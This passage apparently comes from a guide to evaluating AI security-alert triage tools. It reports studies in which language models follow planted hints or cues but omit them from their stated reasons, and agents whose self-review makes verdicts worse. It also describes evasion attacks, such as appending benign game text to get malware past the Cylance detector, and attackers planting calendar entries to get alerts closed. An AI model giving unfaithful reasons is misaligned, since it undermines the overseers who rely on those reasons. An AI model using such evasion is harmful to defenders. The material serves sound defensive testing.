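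A reviewer can test an explanation by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and explaining the same alert again. The feature ranking should change completely, because the model has lost everything it learned. If the ranking barely changes, it didn't depend on what the model had learned. An edge detector would fail this test because its output depends only on the image. According to Fan and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues used randomisation tests of this kind on methods that highlight parts of an image, and found that some widely used ones depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data.

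Decision trees have no weights to randomise, but the vendor can shuffle the labels in the training data and retrain, which also removes what the model had learned.

Some similarity is normal even with a faithful method. Integrated Gradients, for example, assigns an attribution of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, whatever the model's weights. The reviewer should therefore compare only features that differ from the baseline. Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, so a method could pass and still rank the features badly.

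### Plant a known cue

With a real model, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. The vendor can create a test case with a known answer by adding a harmless marker, such as an unusual port number, to most of the attack alerts in a copy of the training data and retraining the model on that copy. The reviewer first confirms that adding or removing the marker changes the score, then checks whether the explanation ranks the marker near the top. The first step is essential because the model may have ignored the marker, in which case an explanation that leaves it out is correct. The test is easier than real use because a planted marker is usually a stronger and simpler clue than anything in genuine data.

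In a related test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered features of the input and checked whether LIME ranked them highly. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first about 6% of the time, and the rule-abiding version did so about 15% of the time.

A reviewer can also add features that the model doesn't use, which should get no credit. Mohseni and colleagues worked out what happens when these are copies of a feature the model does use and SHAP fills in missing features with realistic values. Once any one of these equivalent features is known, the others add no information, so the first to be included gets all the credit. With m equivalent features, each comes first in 1/m of the possible orders and so gets 1/m of the credit. A feature with a credit of 0.8 would drop to 0.2 after the reviewer added three copies, and each unused copy would also get 0.2. The prediction closely matched their experiments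 on a public malware dataset, in which the two detectors and their accuracy stayed the same.

### Compare several methods

The reviewer can also run two or more methods on the same alerts and check whether they agree, which they often don't. Fan and colleagues applied five methods to the same models and apps and found that the average overlap between their top features was below 0.3. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. Agreement hasn't improved much since. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on a single neural network in 2026 and found a correlation of −0.14 between the two rankings, so features that one method ranked higher had a slight tendency to rank lower in the other.

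Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, since they may use different baselines and so measure different things. If the baselines match, the removal and keep-only tests can help decide between them. Agreement is also only weak evidence that the methods are right, because they can share an assumption. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed almost perfectly (0.97) on one of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets, where both used the same neural network and the same rule for choosing a baseline.

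*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* is the most relevant comparison for a SOC because it used alerts from a working one. The data cover 60 days in early 2022 at TalTech, where people had labelled groups of network alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers took 10,000 of each and trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on 80% of them. The model made 15 mistakes on the remaining 4,000. The researchers then used four methods to explain 2,000 of its classifications.

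| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Share of weight on analysts' features (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
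| Analysts' features among the top five (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The faithfulness correlation is a form of removal test. The researchers replaced random groups of features with baseline values and compared the change in the model's output with each group's total importance. To test monotonicity, they added features in order of importance and checked whether the output rose steadily. Complexity is lower when a few features account for most of the total importance.

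DeepLIFT scored best on every measure except complexity, where Integrated Gradients did. But the faithfulness of DeepLIFT's explanations varied between alerts (standard deviation 0.27), so a good average doesn't guarantee a good explanation of any particular alert.

The last two rows of the table, which the researchers call "reliability", compare the explanations with five features that TalTech's analysts consider important, such as which rule fired and how often it fires. This is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. The share of weight is also a poor measure. DeepLIFT's average share is 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, probably because positive and negative weights nearly cancel in some alerts and the researchers divided by their sum.

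Other studies that tested faithfulness by removing or replacing features have picked different winners.

| Study | Models | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Four neural networks for malware and vulnerable code | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
| Fan and colleagues | Random forests for Android malware | LIME | LEMNA |
| TalTech study | LSTM for network alerts | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients |
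| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Neural networks for network traffic | SHAP | LIME |

The studies didn't all test the same methods, and they measured the effect of removing features in different ways. Warnecke and colleagues, for example, tracked the fall in score, while Fan and colleagues counted only changes of verdict. If the SOC's cut-off was 0.4, the second method in the invented example would get no credit by Fan and colleagues' standard, because the score of 0.46 is still above the cut-off.

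Even so, Warnecke and colleagues' general recommendation of Integrated Gradients has not held up on network data, although their warning that methods are not interchangeable has held up well. Citing a published study to justify an explanation method shows very little about a vendor's product, so the vendor should run the tests on the model it sells.

### When the explanation is informative and the model is bad

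An explanation that passes these tests can still cite a feature unrelated to security, because the model may have learned to rely on it. Warnecke and colleagues found that such features strongly influenced all four of their detectors. The PDF detector, for instance, used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. A reviewer who finds such a feature should distrust the model but keep using the explanation method.

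In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) used a tool called Trustee to look for such problems. Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate a model's verdicts, corrects the tree where the two disagree, and keeps only the branches that handle the most cases, so an expert can read the result.

One of the models they examined had learned to tell whether traffic came through a VPN, an encrypted private connection, and its developers had reported almost perfect accuracy. A decision tree using only three bytes of each recording reproduced all of the model's classifications. Those bytes were enough because of a difference in the dataset that was unrelated to how VPN traffic behaves. The ordinary recordings included a header that most of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one group and part of a hardware address in the other.

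Jacobs and colleagues then checked the tree against the model. They changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like ordinary traffic, which, according to the tree, should have made the model misclassify all of them. Its accuracy didn't change until they altered the first 128 bytes, when it fell to about that of a coin toss. The model had learned other shortcuts in the same headers, so the tree had matched every verdict without fully describing how the model reached them. A reviewer given a simple imitation of a model should test it on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.

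The same thing happened with a model that detects Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The tree separated these attacks by the size of the server's largest packet, which makes some sense. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the next best feature was the total time between the server's packets, because whoever generated the attacks had left the connections open. The researchers then made 1,000 new attacks with packets of similar size but closed each connection promptly. By the first tree's rule, the model should have caught them all, but it missed every one.

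A third model, an intrusion detector, relied on a packet's time-to-live, a counter that drops each time a router passes the packet on. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the model could use the counter to tell them apart. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and other prominent features and retrained the model, until only one optional field was left. The model still scored 0.99 out of 1. In a retraining test, that score would count against the explanation, but here it stayed high because the dataset contained many shortcuts. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

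Members of the same group, including Willinger and Ferreira, later extended this work in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* They report on nine models from eight networking papers, all with nearly perfect published scores. They judged that none could be trusted outside its original data and traced every fault to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used. They chose the papers informally, so the result can't show how common such faults are. Newer data hasn't solved the problem. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found patterns tied to network addresses and timestamps in a modern dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices.

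Once a reviewer suspects a shortcut, the next step is to change the data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes how researchers extracted a tree, removed the shortcut it revealed and retrained the model, repeating this until the trees showed no obvious shortcut. LIME and SHAP had pointed to the same time-to-live shortcut, but the researchers considered that evidence insufficient by itself. For a SOC, the most convincing evidence comes from testing the tool on new attacks that lack the suspected shortcut, as in the Heartbleed test. If the tool misses them, its earlier accuracy does not justify letting it close alerts of that kind.

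## Test the written reasons of a language model that closes alerts

A triage agent's explanations are usually written in prose rather than as a list of features. A reviewer can still change the input and rerun the agent, but has to compare the result with a sentence such as "Business travel: the user is meeting a client in Lisbon".

### How an agent produces a verdict and a reason

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To make a triage agent, developers write a program that gives the model instructions, the alert and a list of searches it can request. The model then generates a request, such as a search for every sign-in to the accountant's account since Monday. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, the model generates a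 verdict and a reason.

The model writes the reason for its verdict the same way it writes everything else, by continuing a text that already contains the alert and the search results. The reason is not a record of the billions of arithmetic operations that produced the verdict. It can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, and even then the reason and the verdict may both depend on something the reason leaves out.

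Many models also generate a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is closer to the decision because the answer builds on it, but it is still output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, its raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the computation can lose information. A summary may omit expressions of doubt and changes of direction, which makes the reasoning look tidier than it was.

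A model's final answer can omit much of what its chain of thought mentions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) studied cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 12 models, a keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A SOC that sees only the final reason should therefore ask the vendor for the raw chain of thought.

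### Separate the log from the interpretation

The surrounding program can log every query and result, and a reviewer can check that log against the original systems. The model's written interpretation of the results needs a different kind of check. For the Lisbon alert, the log might show a search for new forwarding rules between 07:00 and 07:32 that ran without error and matched nothing. The model might then write "no sign that an attacker has a foothold" as its reason. The log entry is correct, but one search over 32 minutes can't support such a broad conclusion.

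A log also has to distinguish a search that matched nothing from one that failed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test environment for triage agents. ALERT-BENCH keeps the server's error message when a query fails and records an empty result when a valid query finds nothing.

Even a complete log shows only what the model received. To find out what it used, a reviewer has to change something.

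### The paired test

In a paired test, the reviewer runs the model twice on inputs that differ in one item. If the verdict changes, the item mattered, and a faithful reason should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they planted hints in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. Models followed the hints and then justified their answers without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to run the test on reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

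Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases relied on the hint. The share that relied on it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of this share.

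These percentages depend heavily on how the test is done. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method raised the overall share from 69.7% to 82.6%. A vendor who quotes one of these percentages should also give the wording of the hints and the rule for counting a mention.

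How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged one that came from "unauthorized access" to the answers in 79.4% of cases, but a reminder that they had supposedly given the same answer before in only 35.5%. A triage agent often sees a similar kind of hint in how the SOC closed similar alerts in the past, so a reviewer should test early whether its written reasons acknowledge those closures.

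Two newer studies help predict which omissions are likely. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could already answer, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints stated the wrong answer, while others required the model to work it out, for example through modular arithmetic. When the hint stated the wrong answer, models chose that answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose it with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. It was close to zero for most models when they had to work out the hinted answer.

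The likely explanation is that a model has to write out a difficult calculation to do it, so its written reasoning shows that it used the hint. But Dhoot and colleagues can't rule out that models are less likely to follow a hint when they have to reason about it. If the first explanation holds for alerts, a SOC should worry most about clues that need no reasoning, such as a familiar laptop, a trusted publisher or an earlier closure. A conclusion that the agent pieces together from four logs is more likely to show up in its written reasoning.

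*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers a situation closer to that of a triage agent, which gets most of its evidence from tools. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models a cue about a user's preferences, such as political views, using identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result. In every model, the chain of thought was less likely to record a decision to follow the cue when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

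Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, a related gap, in how often models followed a cue without recording the decision, narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting cues from the user. Asking for honest reasons in the agent's instructions therefore doesn't replace testing the reasons it gives.

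None of these experiments used security alerts. The models answered exam questions or gave opinions, and in Gema and colleagues' study the researchers had already filled in the tool call. The results show that models often don't mention items that influenced their output, but they can't be used to estimate how often any particular triage product does this.

### A paired test for one alert

To test the agent on the Lisbon alert, the reviewer saves the alert and the logs as they stood when the agent closed it, so every run searches the same data. The reviewer then makes pairs of copies that differ in one item and runs the agent 20 times on each copy, because verdicts can vary by chance. Canale found that one of the Gemini models repeated all 169 of its verdicts on a second run, but Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

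These results are invented. The fourth column counts the reasons that relied on the item in the 20 runs where it was present.

| Item | Closed with item | Closed without item | Reasons that rely on item | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of her usual laptop | 20 | 2 | 3 | Decisive, usually omitted |
| Client meeting in her calendar | 20 | 20 | 18 | Cited, but removing it changes nothing |
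| Note that an analyst closed a similar alert last week | 20 | 13 | 0 | Some influence, never mentioned |
| New email-forwarding rule | 1 | 20 | 20 | Decisive and cited |
| Original ticket number (replaced with another) | 20 | 20 | 0 | No influence, as expected |

The written reasons fail most clearly on the laptop, which decides the verdict but is missing from 17 of the 20 reasons. The calendar is harder to judge, because the meeting might have been a second, sufficient ground for closure, like the revoked signature on a blocklisted file. The laptop row makes that unlikely, because the agent closed the alert in only two of those runs when the laptop was unfamiliar, even though the meeting was still included.

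The difference between 20 closures and 13 for the note about last week's alert is probably real. If the note had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. The forwarding rule passes, but that result covers only the agent's reasons for escalating. An agent can explain its escalations well and its closures badly, so the reviewer should count the two separately.

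The reviewer has to decide in advance what counts as relying on an item. "The user has a meeting in Lisbon" only mentions the meeting, while "closed because the meeting explains the location" gives it as a reason for closing the alert. Gema and colleagues count only a stated decision to act on a cue, since a model can mention a cue and then follow it without saying so. Two people should independently label a sample of the reasons before a program labels the rest.

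A changed item can also change what the agent investigates. If the laptop is unfamiliar, the agent might run an extra search, find a suspicious download and escalate because of that. A reason that cites the download would then be faithful even though it omits the laptop. The reviewer can find such cases by comparing the query logs, or avoid them by holding the search results fixed and rerunning only the final step.

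The reviewer should repeat the test on a few dozen alerts of each type that the agent may close. Even then, the test can only find influences that someone thought to change.

### ALERT-BENCH

An agent can describe its decision accurately and still close an alert about a real attack. ALERT-BENCH measures how often that happens, and its logs also record what the agents did before they closed each alert.

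Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs from an attack scenario through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Each agent received one alert at a time and could search for other alerts, follow a user or network address through the logs, count events over time, look for unusual patterns and look up machines. It then had to close or escalate the alert. The correct answers stayed hidden until scoring.

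All five agents used GPT-4.1 but differed in how they organised the work. The paper gives some results only as rates, so the counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
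| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design did best, although it still closed two in five attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification did worst and used more than six times as much text per alert. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so how these agents failed is more useful than the exact rates.

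Agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five agent designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing.

Across all five designs, agents found nothing and closed the alert 1,148 times, and in 211 of those cases (18.4%) the alert belonged to the attack. Attack alerts made up nearly the same share of the whole sample (18.0%), so on this data, closing an alert because the searches returned nothing was no safer than closing one at random. An agent might truthfully write that it found no related activity, and a reader would need the log to learn that it had found no records at all.

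This is a correlation, and some attack alerts may be harder both to find records for and to judge. But a comparison of the two simplest designs suggests that the searches matter. Of the 120 attack alerts for which Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches found no records more often.

Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into needless escalations, while Chain-of-Verification missed 54 of the 121 attack alerts it had caught before its review. Self-Refine retrieved no new record for 74 of its 95 changes, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it already had. A line in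 a written reason such as "I have double-checked this verdict" should therefore not count as evidence that the verdict is correct.

Closing an alert should take more evidence than escalating it, because people may never look at a closed alert again. None of the five designs consistently gathered more evidence before closing. They ran 0.86 to 1.25 times as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them retrieved less before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

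### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a remedy called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among three language-model roles and an ordinary program. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs them. It writes each outcome to a permanent ledger as records found, nothing found or search failed.
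3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit at this point.
4. The Adversary checks the proposal against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that something specific is missing.
5. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection. Escalation needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. Closure needs evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify it. If an important gap remains, the Judge can order another round, up to a limit of three.

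In one case, the alert was a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the account in three minutes and proposed escalation, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and only 12 of those were harmless. It caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five other designs missed. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, so a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $2,600 a day.

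The debate between the roles can't explain most of this improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. The full system escalated one harmless alert, compared with the Strategist's five, but used about five and a half times as much text. Its combined score for missed attacks and false alarms (F1) was 0.952 against 0.917, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the main test, the Judge never ordered a second round and overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert, so the review stages reduced false alarms but did not escalate any attack alert that the Strategist had proposed to close.

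Much of the gain in caught attacks probably came from the Strategist's instructions, which include treating closure as the riskier decision and retrying empty searches with other terms or time windows. They also include the advice that, for scanning, the alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack. That advice fits this test very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a web server for hidden directories or WordPress weaknesses.

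The sample is also easier than it looks, because two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. The agents couldn't know this, since they never saw the labels, but a high score on this sample is weak evidence that an agent can catch attacks that resemble normal work. AIDA closed four of the five attack alerts that involved anything other than web scanning. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a buyer should ask about cases like these.

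AIDA's results in a second scenario are somewhat reassuring. Only 20 of the 337 alerts (about 6%) belonged to the attack, which included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed the last one because the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert, and the other two roles accepted that as sufficient. Both scenarios come from the same family of datasets, and Tsegai and colleagues call for tests on independently collected data.

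Results also depended on the model. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA's F1 score with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched its score with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught fewer than one attack alert in ten. A SOC should therefore repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

### Check the evidence that a reason cites

If a tool has to cite a record for each factual claim, software can check whether the record exists and contains the stated user, time and address. It is harder to check whether the record supports the conclusion.

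In Canale's simulated company, the models had to list the events behind each verdict, and every event they cited was in the evidence. But on real attacks, only 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack. Some of the others may have been useful context, such as a normal sign-in for comparison, but an analyst who took every cited event as part of the attack would misunderstand what happened.

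Real citations didn't prevent wrong closures either. Of 59 alerts that showed the model an event from an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and a smaller Gemini model closed 31. Canale also trained the small open model further, rewarding correct verdicts and citations of events from the attack, and penalising invented citations. Before this training, the model closed 36% of the attack alerts of types it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the training run. The reward for verdicts may have caused this increase, because it made closing an alert worthwhile even when the chance of an attack was nearly 40%.

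Other tools may invent more, and an assistant in one university SOC named an indicator of attack that its evidence didn't support. The check for missing records uses few enough resources to run on every closure. People then need to read a sample and judge whether the cited records justify the verdict.

Another language model may not be a reliable judge of these written reasons. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models vote on whether analyses of possible security flaws in program code were correct. The models were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect, the jury marked only four as incorrect, and it tended to choose "partially correct" instead. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost none of the analyses.

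In one case, the jury unanimously accepted an analysis that two human experts rejected. The analysis claimed that hidden null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The danger didn't exist, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A model that reviews reasons needs its own test on reasons that people have already marked, including plenty of wrong ones.

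### What a summary leaves out

Checking citations can't reveal an important fact that the text omits. To find such omissions, someone has to compare the text with the whole case, as Google's security analysts did in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025). The study involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including phishing, malware and exposed passwords. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized each incident from the full investigation notes. Fifteen of the analysts then compared the model's summaries with ones that colleagues had written at the time, without being told which were which.

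The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. In 35% of cases they objected that the model had left out important details, and in 42% that it had introduced factual errors. One summary, for example, stated that someone had fixed a misconfiguration when nobody had. These percentages come from the analysts' explanations of their preferences, so they may miss errors that the analysts didn't think worth mentioning.

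The model had an easier task than a triage agent because the notes already contained all the facts it needed. But the notes sometimes also contained early theories that the investigators later dropped, and the model is now more than two years old. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a SOC can measure this in the same way on its own closed cases.

The summaries were much better after analysts edited them. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of cases, and preferred the human summaries in 11%. Nobody reads or edits the reason for an automatic closure before it takes effect, so the 35% and 42% are the more relevant figures for those reasons.

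### Assurances from other tools

A reason often repeats what another tool reported, such as "the file has a valid signature" or "no antivirus engine flagged it". In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat such statements when they look for security flaws in code. The models received code with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported that a safety check was present, and others falsely reported that one was missing. The models could have found either error by reading the code.

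False assurances did far more harm than false warnings, reducing the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations and sometimes improved it, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

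The problem was mostly that the model didn't check the claims. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82%, but most of the improvement disappeared on new code.

A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checks every claim against the code, and a second call makes the decision with the refuted claims marked. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The separation may explain the gain, since Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, which had the model review its verdict within the same text, mostly made results worse.

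Liu and Gao didn't test alerts, but triage agents routinely receive assurances, and attackers have reason to plant false ones. Some of the most misleading assurances are true. For example, no engine on VirusTotal flagged the 3CX app, so a step that only verified that statement would have let the app through. The agent also has to check whether the assurance is relevant to the alert, and a clean file scan doesn't explain why a telephone app was injecting code into another program.

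## Test whether an attacker can change the score or verdict

A false assurance can mislead a tool only if it is in the tool's input. In a SOC, the attacker may be the one who puts it there, because logs, emails and files contain many fields whose content an attacker can write. A tester should list these fields before trying to change a score or verdict.

### List what the attacker can write

| Alert about | Attacker can write | Attacker can influence | Attacker normally can't reach |
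|---|---|---|---|
| An email | Subject, text, links, attachments, displayed sender name | The sending domain's age and reputation, and whether it passes sender checks | The company's list of suppliers, the receiving server's record of the connection |
| A sign-in | Attempted username, browser description, a copied laptop identifier | Country, network, time of day and, after enough sign-ins, what looks normal for the account | The company's travel bookings, its register of laptops |
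| A program file | Code, text, file name, the command that starts it | Digital signature, reputation, antivirus results | The company's list of approved software, the date the file first appeared on its network |

People tend to put too much trust in the evidence in the middle column, such as valid signatures. In 2019, Microsoft described how attackers impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates and then used them to sign malware. The X_TRADER download that led to the 3CX attack also had a valid signature.

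An attacker with more access can change more of the evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an outsider with no credentials, who can still write the web addresses, browser descriptions and attempted usernames in a server's log because the server records whatever it receives. An intruder in the accountant's email account can probably edit her calendar too. If the agent's verdict on the Lisbon alert had depended on the client meeting, the intruder could have added that meeting to get the alert closed. Her flight booking is good evidence if it comes from the company's travel system, but not if it is a confirmation email in the same mailbox.

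### How harmless content lowers a score

Suppose a model adds up the evidence about a file and converts the total, x, into a score with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suspicious features contribute +3, so the score is 0.95. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the malicious code alone and adds content that the model associates with ordinary software, which contributes −4. The total is now −1 and the score is 0.27. The program behaves as before, but a SOC with a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer see the alert.

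In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber changed the verdicts of a Cylance antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers found that the model was strongly biased towards one computer game, so they appended text from the game to malware. Their summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that this worked for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only a few tries and would not have to rewrite the malware.

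Cylance released a patch three days after the researchers published. It added checks for tampering, limited features that had gained disproportionate weight and removed the ones easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features for other attacks. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

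*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested attacks on Android malware detectors that add pieces of harmless apps to malware the detectors had caught. An attacker who chose pieces at random, with no knowledge of the detector, got an average of 62% of this malware past the detectors whose scores could fall when content was added, including two designed to resist such additions. An attacker with full access to the model got 96% through. The test was deliberately severe, with up to 100 pieces per app, and the researchers calculated the effects from stored records of what each piece adds. Still, the 62% shows that keeping a model secret offers little protection.

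Retraining on attacked apps helped some detectors much more than others. When Herzog and colleagues included such apps in monthly retraining, the full-access attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against one detector but stayed at 100% against another.

Padding a file can also help malware evade a detector when the underlying model's verdicts don't change. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tested detectors that compute a score from a model's output about each file. Harmless padding that filled a quarter of the input changed about 4% of the model's individual answers and none of its verdicts. But it shifted many scores just enough to put them below the cut-off, and one version of the detector went from catching 88% of 111 malware files to 50%. A tester should therefore check the final score against the SOC's real cut-off.

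### Monotone models

In a monotone model, added content can never lower the score. The simplest way to build one is to forbid negative weights. The attacker's extra content then contributes 0 instead of −4, and the score stays at 0.95.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that an attacker cannot lower a file's score by adding content if two conditions hold. Adding content must never reduce any feature, and the score must never fall when a feature rises. Many standard features fail the first condition because they measure proportions. If 60 of a file's 100 text strings look suspicious, the proportion is 60%. An attacker who adds 200 ordinary strings reduces it to 20% without removing anything, and the score may then fall even if the model meets the second condition.

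Gimenez and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on 200 malware files. Two monotone models that used a standard feature set withstood every attack on only 71.5% and 73.5% of the files, slightly worse than similar models without the constraint. When the models instead used 40 features chosen because they are hard to reduce, both withstood every attack on every file. Constraining only part of a model can also fail. Herzog and colleagues forbade negative weights only in a neural network's last layer, and the attacker with full access still succeeded every time. So a buyer told that a product is "monotone" should ask whether that is true of every step from the file to the score.

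The protection causes more false alarms. A harmless administrator's tool might have the same +3 from suspicious features and a genuine −4 from ordinary content. The original model gives it 0.27, but the monotone model gives it 0.95 because it ignores benign evidence, whether or not an attacker planted it. A SOC can raise its cut-off to remove these false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks.

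Making a model monotone can make it much worse at detecting malware. In Gimenez and colleagues' tests with the 40 features, a model made of decision trees ranked a random piece of malware above a random harmless file 92% of the time, and its monotone version did so 76% of the time. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, monotone versions of three existing Android detectors had F1 scores 23% to 65% lower than the originals.

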